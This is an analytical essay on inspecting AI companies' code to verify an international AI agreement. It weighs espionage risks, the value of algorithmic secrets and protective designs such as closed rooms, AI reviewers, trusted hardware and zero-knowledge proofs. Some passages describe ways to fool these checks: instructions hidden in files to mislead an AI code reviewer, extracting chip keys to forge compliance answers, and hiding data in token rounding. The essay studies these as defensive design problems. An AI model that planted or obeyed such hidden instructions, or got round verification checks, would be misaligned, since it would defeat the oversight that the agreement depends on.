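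Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without the other side's permission by intercepting messages, breaking into computers and recruiting informants. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will flood the world with disinformation and noise and so make human sources more important. But it also notes that counter-intelligence services may use AI to predict where case officers will operate, which would put those sources in more danger. A government that learns of a violation from an informant may also be unable to prove it to anyone else without exposing the informant.

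### Does inspection push cheating elsewhere?

AI Frontiers argues that large hidden projects would be hard to run because chip production is concentrated and difficult to conceal. The 66 sites in the example would need chips, power and skilled staff for years, and a single mistake could expose them. Rodriguez and Cox report a further claim that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the legal ones.

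Good inspections at declared sites give a cheat more reason to work somewhere else, as happened in Iraq. During the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site.

Inspecting code can be very useful even if it only pushes violations elsewhere. If nobody checked the code, a government could quietly use a tenth of the world's chips, or 2.2 million in the example, for forbidden training at its declared sites. If inspectors could reliably prevent this, the government would have only 330,000 chips scattered elsewhere. That would seriously hinder a big training run, but not a small round of post-training, which needs only a hundred chips that a government could put almost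 anywhere.

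## What could a rival state gain from reading the code?

An inspector who looks for forbidden training runs will also see how the permitted ones work. If the inspector works for a rival government, the files that prove compliance could help that government train better models, break into the company's computers or prepare for a war. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford survey, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and describes it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines.

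### The value of better methods

Companies worry most about their algorithmic secrets. These include any unpublished technique or know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper, from a model's architecture to the way a company cleans its data, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND.

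Many such secrets reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. For example, a mixture-of-experts model processes each token with only some of its weights, whereas an ordinary language model uses all of them. If a mixture-of-experts model uses a fifth of its weights for each token but needs 1.5 times as much text to reach the same test score as an ordinary model of the same size, training takes 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 times as many operations, so the company gets about 3.3 times as much out of each chip. Most improvements are much smaller, but their effects multiply. Four that each make the chips 1.3 times as productive will together make them almost 2.9 times as productive.

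Estimates of how fast these gains accumulate vary widely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a threefold gain each year, based on language models from 2012 to 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about the same rate in the falling cost of running models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6 when the data and the size of the model stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the possible rate at 60, measured by how quickly it becomes cheaper to match an ability that an earlier model already had. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is ten, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and he says that guess could easily change.

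At these rates, a rival that trains its models on 500,000 H100-equivalents would gain the equivalent of many more chips by learning methods a year ahead of its own. That 500,000 is a quarter of the roughly 2 million that Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply for China.

| Yearly gain from better methods | 500,000 chips with methods a year ahead do the work of | With methods seven months ahead |
|---|---|---|
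| 1.6 (Gundlach) | 800,000 | 660,000 |
| 3 (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) | 1.5 million | 950,000 |
| 10 (Epoch AI) | 5 million | 1.9 million |

At the threefold rate, a year's lead is worth a million extra chips, or $30 billion at $30,000 each. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The lead in methods is probably shorter, because having fewer chips also holds Chinese companies back. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

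The table may also overstate what the code would reveal. Epoch AI's author thinks that much of the measured gain comes from better training data. An inspector couldn't memorise the data, but could remember how the company made it. Some of the gain also comes from ideas that researchers have already published. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older architecture to the transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. But the study covers the years up to 2023, when companies published more than they do now, and it extrapolates from experiments far smaller than a real training run.

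The same study found that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If newer methods behave the same way, a country short of chips will get less from them than the country that invented them.

The experiment logs could be as valuable as the code. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Many experiments fail, and a rival that reads the logs can skip those and use its chips on the ones that worked. The final source code contains only the successes, often without an explanation of why they are there.

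Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare stealing a model's weights, which a thief can use immediately, with stealing a training method, which can improve every later model. The method is useful only to a thief with enough chips, data and skilled engineers. That requirement would stop most countries from using a stolen method, but China has the engineers and the data, and better methods partly make up for its shortage of chips.

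### Help for an attacker

An attacker can also use source code to find weaknesses in a company's software, and AI systems can now do much of the searching. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest in which seven AI systems searched 54 million lines of open-source code. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 a task. Models have improved since then, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without any government's help.

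A company can run the same kind of search on its own code before the inspectors arrive, but an attacker needs only one serious flaw that the company missed. Suppose the code contains 40 such flaws and the company fixes 36. If a rival's AI has a one in four chance of finding each of the remaining four, it has a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one. The chance would be lower if both sides used similar AI systems, since these would tend to miss the same flaws.

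A rival government's inspectors would have a good reason to keep quiet about any security flaw they found in the code. Plenty of secure software is open for anyone to read, including the Linux operating system that runs most AI clusters, but outsiders who find a flaw in Linux often report it.

The system's layout may help an attacker more than the code does. Configuration files and logs show which machines hold the weights, who has permission to copy them and what sets off an alarm. They sometimes contain passwords that an engineer forgot to remove. The experts RAND consulted rated exposed passwords and badly configured systems as weaknesses that even amateurs could exploit, and inspectors would read the files where such mistakes appear.

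The same information would help with sabotage. AI Frontiers suggests that if either country refused inspections, the other could still slow that country's AI development by secretly corrupting its training data or attacking its chips. A government that had spent two years reading the training code would know where to interfere and how to make the damage look like an ordinary bug.

### Weights, users and military work

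Inspectors don't need the weights to read the code, but careless permissions could give them access to both. Anyone who can read a file can usually copy it. If the permissions that cover the logs also cover the checkpoint folder, an inspector could copy the 200-gigabyte model from the earlier example in under five hours over an ordinary 100-megabit connection.

Users' data could leak in the same way. Chatbot logs may include what people typed, and an AI company's business customers often give its models confidential documents and code. Foreign inspectors checking the company might learn a lot about those customers, such as a bank or an aircraft maker.

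Governments also use commercial clusters for military and intelligence work. War on the Rocks notes that a monitor checking whether a training run stayed below a threshold could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. The monitor wouldn't need to see the contents of any secret job. Suppose a defence ministry normally uses 5 per cent of a cluster, and its share rises to 30 per cent a few days before a military exercise. If the scheduler's records show the same jump a year later with no exercise announced, a rival might suspect that the military is preparing for something it hasn't disclosed.

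Even a bare summary can be revealing when combined with other evidence. In an example from War on the Rocks, a series of compliance reports shows how often a laboratory runs experiments, and an analyst could compare that with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity use. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, so a host can't know today how much they will reveal.

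### More people who know

Each new reader could lose, sell or repeat a secret. The earlier estimate was 750 inspectors for ten companies. If each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of passing something important to a third party, the chance that at least one did so in a year would be 53 per cent.

The 750 inspectors would join thousands of company employees who could already do the same, but a well-run company limits what each employee knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard this practice, compartmentalization, as the central defence for algorithmic secrets. At their stricter security levels, no single employee should be able to obtain a complete set, so a spy whom a foreign government places in one team learns only that team's methods. An inspector with access to the whole laboratory could learn every team's methods.

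The buyers could be other governments, rival companies or criminals. Most of them couldn't afford to train a frontier model, but post-training methods are cheap to use and work on models that anyone can download. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI systems, were all Chinese and downloadable. A criminal group could apply a leaked method to one of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that wider knowledge of some methods would bring benefits, for example in medicine, and that experts disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

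### When inspectors spy

Inspections also give a foreign government regular contact with the people who know the secrets. RAND's experts considered human spying, including bribery, blackmail and seduction, the most serious threat to algorithmic secrets. Inspectors who work beside a company's researchers and read their messages will learn who is in debt and who resents the boss. The private interviews that help engineers report cheating would also be a convenient opportunity to recruit them. A visitor might leave behind a small listening device, and the verifier's monitoring equipment could contain one.

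American intelligence agencies did something like this in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In 1996 technicians installed equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its office in Baghdad. American technicians also hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders, according to press reports summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Gellman (1999), who broke the story in the Washington Post, wrote that American intelligence had used the inspection teams as cover for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly.

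UNSCOM itself had also been eavesdropping to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. Time reported that UNSCOM inspectors carried radio scanners from Israeli intelligence around the country in backpacks. The United States later helped intercept the coded messages of Iraq's security services and gave UNSCOM only the parts that concerned weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. American officials blamed Iraq for the overlap, because the same units guarded both the weapons and Saddam Hussein. The rest of the intercepted material reportedly helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. Scott Ritter, an inspector who had resigned that August, told the Boston Globe that the Americans had taken over the eavesdropping and shared nothing with UNSCOM. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied handing them control.

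Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998, and the revelations made it much harder to restart them. Arms Control Today wrote that the revelations might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, and UN weapons inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

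Iraq had lost a war and had no inspectors in Washington. The United States and China would inspect each other, and the risk of losing that access if caught spying might restrain both governments. But whole-lab inspection would use American and Chinese inspectors, the arrangement the UN panel wanted to move away from, and an AI company's secrets would be more tempting than anything the Americans could have learned from Iraqi radio traffic.

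### Can states steal the secrets anyway?

A commentary in AI Frontiers replies that inspections would give away little because states can already steal these secrets. Researchers change jobs often, publish their work and post breakthroughs on their company's Slack. A government can bribe or threaten employees, attack networking software or hide spyware in hardware before delivery. The commentary concludes that if a country raced ahead, its methods would soon leak and its rival would catch up in methods anyway.

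RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale for methods.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
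| 3 | Crime syndicate or disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 or reaching level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. This was her personal impression, since companies don't publish their levels. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed standard for the top level, appeared only in May 2026. If she is right, a routine state operation has a good chance of success at most companies. RAND thinks the most capable states can mount more than 100 of these operations a year. At $10 million, one operation would cost a three-thousandth of the $30 billion that a year's methods are worth in the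 example.

Known thefts have needed much less than an inspector's access to the code. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. Over about a year, he had pasted text from the company's files into a notes program, saved it as PDFs and uploaded more than 1,000 files to his own account. The files covered Google's chips and the software that runs its AI clusters. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fake accounts to question its models and train their own on the answers, which doesn't require access to Anthropic's code. *Are open models catching up*, from SemiAnalysis, describes a repeated cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and others work out how it did so.

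But a thief usually gets only some of the methods, and gets them late. Suppose a rival steals a complete set once a year, so that its knowledge is six months old on average. If methods improve threefold each year, the company will still get about 1.7 times as much from each chip as the rival does. Weekly inspections would eliminate nearly all of this advantage. For the rival with 500,000 training chips, moving from yearly theft to weekly access would be worth about 370,000 more chips, or $11 billion. That is a little over a third of the value of a full year's lead, so "little is lost" is too strong even if theft works every year.

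Lawful access is also more reliable than theft. A company can plant false documents to mislead thieves, and RAND recommends such traps at level 4. Under an agreement, the host would have to prove that the files were genuine, and its engineers would have to explain any part that the inspectors didn't understand.

A company can improve its security after a theft. RAND thinks frontier companies could probably begin on the measures for the first three security levels today, although the top two levels would require shielded buildings, limits on researchers' travel and perhaps government help. Those measures would slow research, and experts disagreed about whether they were worth it. A company that is insecure in 2026 might be much harder to steal from in 2029. But if it had opened its files to a rival's inspectors in the meantime, the added security would protect only what it developed after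 they left.

The reply from AI Frontiers is also mostly about trade secrets, but a rival that already had every training method would still gain from watching a military customer's jobs in real time or from meeting the engineers each week.

### If both sides know the same methods

If China learned American training methods from the code, the American lead would shrink but might not disappear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the total. The five companies would therefore have about 14 million, seven times China's 2 million. If American methods were also a year ahead, and methods improved threefold each year, the five could do 21 times as much useful work as China. With the same methods, China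 would reduce that lead to seven times.

A cap on training computation would make the leading side's methods more valuable. If neither side may use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, extra chips can't produce a more capable one, and the side with better methods leads. An agreement that sets such a cap is also the kind that would require the leader to reveal its methods.

The METR staff member who writes for Planned Obsolescence supports total research transparency while conceding that the United States would give up "a huge chunk" of its lead. If rivals could copy their methods, companies would be less eager to rush them out and would have less reason to pay for research. Weaker incentives to fund research are a drawback in ordinary commerce but might be welcome in an agreement meant to slow AI down.

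A closer race could also be more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of an AI race in which each team can go faster by taking less care. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still keep its lead, while one that sees a rival just behind it will take more risks to stay in front. In the model, the danger grew as teams learned more about one another's abilities. The model has no inspectors or enforceable limits, though, so it is a better guide to what might happen if the agreement failed than to what would happen while it worked.

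If the agreement failed, the side that is behind would have gained more from reading the code. War on the Rocks points out that a government expecting a lasting advantage from its lead has no reason to join, while the one behind might welcome monitoring. If the agreement collapsed after two years, the United States would still have its chips, but China would have learned two years of American methods and could use them on all its chips, declared or hidden. The United States would have learned two years of Chinese methods too, but the exchange would be fair only if the Chinese companies had kept up.

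## How could access be given without giving the secrets away?

Inspectors seldom need to know more than whether a company has broken a rule. The simplest way to limit what else they learn is to have them read the code in a locked room. Stricter designs protect more secrets by keeping people away from the code altogether, but they let inspectors answer fewer of their questions.

### Reading rooms

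Governments have been reading Microsoft's commercial source code for more than twenty years. In January 2003, the company announced a Government Security Program that would give national governments controlled access to Windows code (Microsoft 2003). More than 100 agencies from over 40 countries and international organisations now take part, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*. Agencies can read selected code through a read-only web portal, which Microsoft typically requires them to use before they visit in person.

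Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* lists secure sites for the visits in the United States, Belgium, Singapore, Brazil and China. Fortune (2016) reported the opening of the Beijing site, so an American company already has a place in China where officials can study its code. Visits last from one day to two weeks. Visitors use a rack of servers and eight computers on a private network, with software for searching the code and turning finished programs back into readable instructions. They can add their own tools if Microsoft approves them. They can also compile parts of the code and compare finished programs with the ones Microsoft ships, a check that Huawei's reviewers in Britain found very difficult.

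American courts have stricter rules, because in patent cases a company may have to show its code to experts working for a competitor. The *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, a model agreement from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, has the experts read the code on a secured computer with no internet connection and forbids them to copy any of it onto a device. The owner may watch them, but only to prevent copying. The experts can ask for paper copies of limited portions that they need for court documents. In *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, a 2013 case, the court also approved a ban on phones, though Apple promised to provide a land line, and made the experts take their notes on an encrypted computer supplied by Apple.

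Treaty inspectors could work under the same rules. They could bring only approved tools into the room and take only screened notes out. To check that the code in the room was the code that ran, they could compare it with the hashes filed before each job. Whoever screened their notes would learn what they suspected. One remedy would be to lock the working notes in a safe at the site and let the host screen only the final report.

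The host has to trust inspectors not to reveal what they remember, because screening their notes can't prevent that. Nobody could memorise the millions of lines of code in Windows, but an expert could remember without notes that a model uses a fifth of its weights for each token. Microsoft also chooses which code to show and which governments to admit, while a company under inspection would have much less choice.

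### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a state that suspects another of cheating request a challenge inspection of almost any site. The site may be a drug factory or an air base with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty therefore provides for managed access, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the team may see.

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. The host can also offer random access, where inspectors choose a set number of buildings to enter. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting them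 look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and may not document anything clearly unrelated to the suspicion.

This could work well for some questions about code. In the earlier example, a job declared as a maths evaluation had saved about 400 checkpoints. Suppose the company wants to hide the program because it contains a secret way of generating answers. It could let the inspectors compute the hash of each checkpoint instead of reading the program. If every hash matches the starting model's, the job saved no new weights.

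Random access also limits how much a company reveals. If it covers 200 program files and lets inspectors uncover any ten, it reveals 5 per cent of what it wanted to hide. If five of the files contain a violation, the inspectors have about a 23 per cent chance of uncovering at least one.

Managed access works less well when a rule restricts training methods, because the code the company wants to hide may be the only evidence of a violation. Chemical inspectors can use an instrument that shows only whether a banned substance is present, but nobody has built an equivalent for banned training methods.

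The Convention's timetable also suits chemicals better than code. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives and can then take up to 108 hours to let it in, five days in all. Traces of a nerve agent may stay on a factory wall for longer than that, but digital evidence may be gone by then. Managed access has also rarely been tested under real suspicion, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

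### Choosing and restricting the inspectors

The same annex bars citizens of both the accusing state and the accused state from the inspection team, although the accuser can ask to send an observer. Whole-lab inspection would rely on citizens of the two rival states. If the United States and China followed the Convention instead, they might use Brazilian, Indian or Swiss engineers, so that neither country's officials would read the other's code. But either country could try to recruit the engineers as spies, the engineers' own governments might also be interested in the code, and both countries would have to accept outsiders' judgment on a matter of national security.

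*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that the host require inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another. Colleagues can stop an inspector from photographing a screen or planting a microphone, but not from remembering what they saw. The Convention also lets the host, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of a site. This limits how many people learn the secret, but leaves no colleague to watch the inspector who does.

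The Californian order shows how vetting might work. A party that wants to use an expert must give the other side the person's name, home city, CV, current employer and sources of professional income over the past five years. The other side has 14 days to object. If the two can't agree, the court decides, and the objector must prove that the risk outweighs the need. A treaty would need something like this burden of proof, since a host could otherwise reject every candidate who understood its code. The order also excludes anyone who has ever worked for either party or a competitor, which in AI would worsen the shortage of qualified inspectors.

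The order also has an optional clause that bars experts who have read the secret material from helping to write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. An AI agreement could also keep former inspectors out of AI development for two years. By then their knowledge would have lost much of its value, because the gap between Chinese and American models is much shorter than two years. If inspectors served for four years and then received full pay during the two-year ban, the cost for ten companies would rise from the earlier estimate of $300 million a year to as much as $450 million.

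Such a ban would deter an inspector who hopes to sell a secret to a future employer. But a rival government can learn secrets from its former inspectors without hiring them, by questioning them as soon as they come home.

### Rooms that release only an answer

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with warheads. The radiation from a warhead can confirm that it contains plutonium, but a full measurement would give away details of the design. Researchers therefore developed the information barrier, which seals the detector and its computer in a box that shows only the agreed output, such as a green or red light.

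The *system overview* describes two examples. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and showed inspectors only whether the object had passed. TRIS used custom electronics to perform one specific operation on a compressed radiation measurement. Neither became part of a treaty.

For AI, the overview proposes a closed evaluation room inside the host's data centre, where the verifier could request checks on random samples of the recorded network traffic. The room would contain at least three small clusters, each in its own sealed enclosure: one trusted by the company, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All would receive the same data, re-run the job and check it against the rules. If their results agreed, a short message would leave the room, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

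The cables are part of the protection. The verifier's requests come in through a data diode, a link that carries light in only one direction. A device belonging to the company receives each outgoing message and resends it at a different time, which removes any signal hidden in the timing or the light. The verifier gets a copy of what the device sent, to check that the company hasn't changed the message. Each side then has to trust only its own computers and some glass and cable that both can examine.

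The verifier can have the room screen old records again with better software, which is an advantage over a human visit. A company that wants to cheat in 2027 would also have to get past the checking programs used in 2030.

The main danger to the host is a leak, because the verifier's computer holds code, users' data and perhaps weights in readable form. According to the overview, a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room holding the computer may need only three server racks, which makes it easier to guard than a data centre. But if every data centre has such a room, there are many places to guard. A few shared rooms would be easier to protect, though companies would have to send their secrets off site.

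The room also works only for questions that a program can decide. Software can easily check whether a model is on a list of permitted ones, but deciding whether an experiment counts as research on a dangerous method takes judgement.

### AI reviewers that report only a verdict

An AI model can make judgements of this kind, and its operators can erase it afterwards, whereas they can't erase a human inspector's memory. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposed using a model as a go-between for parties who don't want to show each other their data. Its simplest example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer. They agree on a model, a question and two permitted answers, "first" and "second". Each then enters their wealth, and the model outputs only one of those two answers.

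The model must keep no information from one use to the next. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built into a chip that both parties have X-rayed and compared with its blueprints. The chip loses its memory when the power goes off, and it sits in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They admit that engineers can provide only part of this so far. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, for example, have no mechanism that guarantees their memory is cleared, so operators would have to isolate the machine and restart it between uses. The guarantees would also be weaker than cryptography's, because they depend on how well the model behaves.

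*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype that reviews source code. The verifier sends questions, an AI reviewer searches the company's files, and a filter lets out only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The company hashes every file before the session starts, so it can't change a file once it has seen what the reviewer is looking for. The reviewer keeps nothing after the session. With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits.

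Rowstron tried the system on the code from 21 published computer science papers. When he gave the verifier the wrong paper, it concluded every time that the code did not implement that paper. It also detected that he hadn't yet programmed the limits on questions described in a draft of his own paper. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

Its answers to vaguer questions were less stable. Three of the questions were only about the code, such as whether it seemed complete, but 18 of the 63 answers to them changed when Rowstron swapped the papers and kept the code the same. He believes the results are mostly correct but did not check all of them by hand. An inspectorate could use answers like these to decide which jobs to examine more closely, but it would be reckless to accuse a government based on a single answer.

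Eighty bits can also reveal more than it seems. Ten yes-or-no questions can single out one value among 1,024, so a verifier that chose its questions freely could learn four settings of a training run in a session. With one session for each of the 2,000 jobs that inspectors open every month in the earlier example, the answers could carry up to 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes, which is enough for two ten-kilobyte descriptions of a training method. The agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit the total across all sessions. Answers to fixed questions reveal much less, because nearly all of them will be the expected ones.

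Rowstron doesn't think a system that reads raw files can keep out instructions that a dishonest company has hidden there for the reviewer. His design keeps a signed record of everything the reviewer read so that the trick can be exposed later. But only the company can decrypt the detailed record, so a treaty would have to allow that record to be examined in the closed room.

His tests also sent the code over the internet to Google's Gemini, because models small enough to run inside the protected computer performed worse. A government is unlikely to let a foreign company read its developers' code this way. The treaty version would need a strong model that runs entirely inside the room.

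### Trusted execution environments

Rowstron assumes the reviewer runs in a trusted execution environment, although his prototype only imitated one. In such an environment, each chip has a secret key from its maker. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's hash and signs it with the key, and it encrypts the program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The verifier checks the signature to learn which program is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running AI models in such environments and giving several verifiers evidence that each can check.

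The sealed program would take in the company's code and return a signed answer. The parties wouldn't need three sets of computers, but both would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and whoever manages the keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that sealed environments like this usually give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They are also unsuited to the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

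Physical attacks matter because the host has the chips in its own building for as long as it likes. In October 2025, American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from servers with up-to-date Intel and AMD chips. A host with such a key could sign the answer "compliant" without running the reviewer.

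If the machine is in the company's building, a successful attack by the company destroys the verifier's evidence but reveals none of the company's secrets. If it is in the verifier's building, the verifier's engineers may be able to attack it and read the code. The machine should therefore stay with the company, under seals, cameras and regular inspection.

Nvidia could also secretly give the US government the keys to forge evidence from American data centres, and Chinese inspectors would have no way to tell. Sealed chips may protect a company from a dishonest employee, but two rival governments would need additional safeguards.

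### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the host could show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the hidden parts. For example, a company that has filed a hash of a model's weights can prove that those weights turned a certain input into a certain output. The verifier checks the proof on its own computer and learns nothing about the weights except what the input and output already imply. Both sides have to trust the mathematics and the software that applies it, but not each other's chips.

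The difficulty is that the proofs are slow. In a 2026 test on tiny models, proving that a model had produced one token took more than a million times as long as producing it. That test reproduced the chip's exact rounding. A simplified version that used whole numbers was about ten times faster, but its results differed slightly from the chip's, which left room to hide about 0.3 bits of data in each token.

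Proofs can take less time relative to the original calculation when the model is bigger. The *system overview* cites zkLLM, a system that needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a calculation over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. The calculation itself takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which the chip would finish in about a third of a second at 1.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The proof therefore takes roughly 2,000 times as long as the calculation.

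Even if proving a computation takes a million times as much computing power as running it, the burden may be acceptable if the verifier asks for only a few proofs, chosen at random after the event. A data centre that reserves 0.1 per cent of its computing power for proofs can prove one token in a billion. A company that faked a billion tokens would have a 63 per cent chance of being asked to prove at least one of them and failing.

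It is less clear how much harm a billion fake tokens could do. The tokens would carry only a few gigabytes of hidden data. But a model also passes on intermediate results at every step, perhaps 30 kilobytes in one large recent model, so a billion steps could carry 30 terabytes, enough for one or two copies of a large model's training state. Specialists have also objected that a proof must cover every earlier token in the conversation, which would multiply the computation needed by about 10,000 in a 10,000-token conversation. The company might avoid this by filing hashes of the intermediate results, so that each proof covers a single step. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a frontier model.

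The overview's own calculation is more encouraging. It assumes that a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day. A hundred of those chips, set aside to make proofs at zkLLM's speed, could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all the proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. That would still allow up to 4.8 million bad requests a day, which is tolerable if the rule is meant to prevent large-scale training, but far too many if it is meant to stop the model from helping anyone build a weapon.

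The usual proof systems hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, which may be what the company most wants to protect. Researchers have hidden the architecture too, but only for a type of network used mainly on images. Mistakes in translating a calculation into a proof are another risk, and have allowed false statements to pass.

A proof can show that a calculation was done correctly, but not whether its purpose was acceptable. It can show that a job used fixed weights from a permitted model and so was not training. To prove that a new training method is harmless, someone would first have to define "harmless" as a calculation.

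### What a limit on outgoing data protects

Closed rooms and sealed computers can leak information through radio waves, sound or the power supply. Shielding and deliberate noise can reduce these leaks. In the *system overview*, Cankaya considers it far more realistic to keep them below kilobits per second than to eliminate them, and estimates the cost at less than 1 per cent of the data centre's.

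Suppose the limit is 1 kilobit, or 1,000 bits, per second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, so it would need

8 × 10¹² ÷ 1,000 = 8 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 250 years, to leave. A description of a training method in 10 kilobytes, about four pages of text, is only 80,000 bits and would be out in 80 seconds.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 kilobit per second |
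|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens of training text | 40 terabytes | 10,000 years |
| A trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 250 years |
| The same weights, compressed 16-fold | 63 gigabytes | 16 years |
| A repository of 5 million lines | 200 megabytes | 19 days |
| The changes from a light round of post-training | 20 megabytes | 44 hours |
| A description of a training method | 10 kilobytes | 80 seconds |
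| A 16-character password | 16 bytes | 0.13 seconds |

Researchers have already achieved the 16-fold compression with little loss of ability. If they managed 100-fold, someone could extract the weights in two and a half years, so the limit might have to become stricter over time.

A limit of this kind protects weights and training data very well, and a whole repository for a few weeks, but it does almost nothing for algorithmic secrets. Keeping the four-page description inside the room for even a year would mean holding leaks to at most one bit every six and a half minutes. The agreed messages are easier to control than the leaks. At one yes-or-no answer a day, they would take 219 years to carry four pages out of the room. Limiting a cable doesn't restrict what an inspector remembers, so a host that wants to protect its methods has to limit how many people read them.

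An agreement could combine the designs. AI reviewers in a closed room would screen all the jobs, and a small neutral team would read only the code they flagged, under managed access. With the alarm rates in the earlier example, the team would open 518 of the 50,000 jobs each month instead of 2,000. The team would still see some secrets, and the company would have to accept that it might read the code of innocent jobs.

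| Design | What inspectors can still establish | What the host can still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reading room | What the code does and whether its methods break a rule | Any method that a reader can remember, and clues to security flaws |
| Managed access | Whether a particular suspicion is justified, if there is evidence besides the hidden lines | Methods in the parts that the host has to uncover |
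| Neutral, vetted inspectors | The same as in a reading room or under managed access, if enough experts qualify | The same methods, if a rival recruits an inspector |
| Closed evaluation room | Whether sampled jobs match their records and pass tests that software can apply | The agreed answers, and whatever leaks from the verifier's computer |
| AI reviewer with fixed answers | Probable answers to questions of judgement, as grounds for a closer look | Up to 80 bits a session in Rowstron's design, which add up over many sessions |
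| Trusted execution environment | Which program produced an answer, unless someone has extracted the chip's key | Everything the program reads, if the verifier or the chip maker can break the seal |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That sampled calculations used the declared model | Usually the model's architecture, but not its weights |

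## Could code access start sooner than hardware-based verification?

An administrator could give an inspector read-only access to a company's code and logs in an afternoon, but this access would be of little use until two governments had changed their laws, hired staff and found a way to detect false records. Hardware-based verification relies on features of the chips or on devices installed beside them. Engineers still have to finish designing most of these, though some of the devices are very simple.

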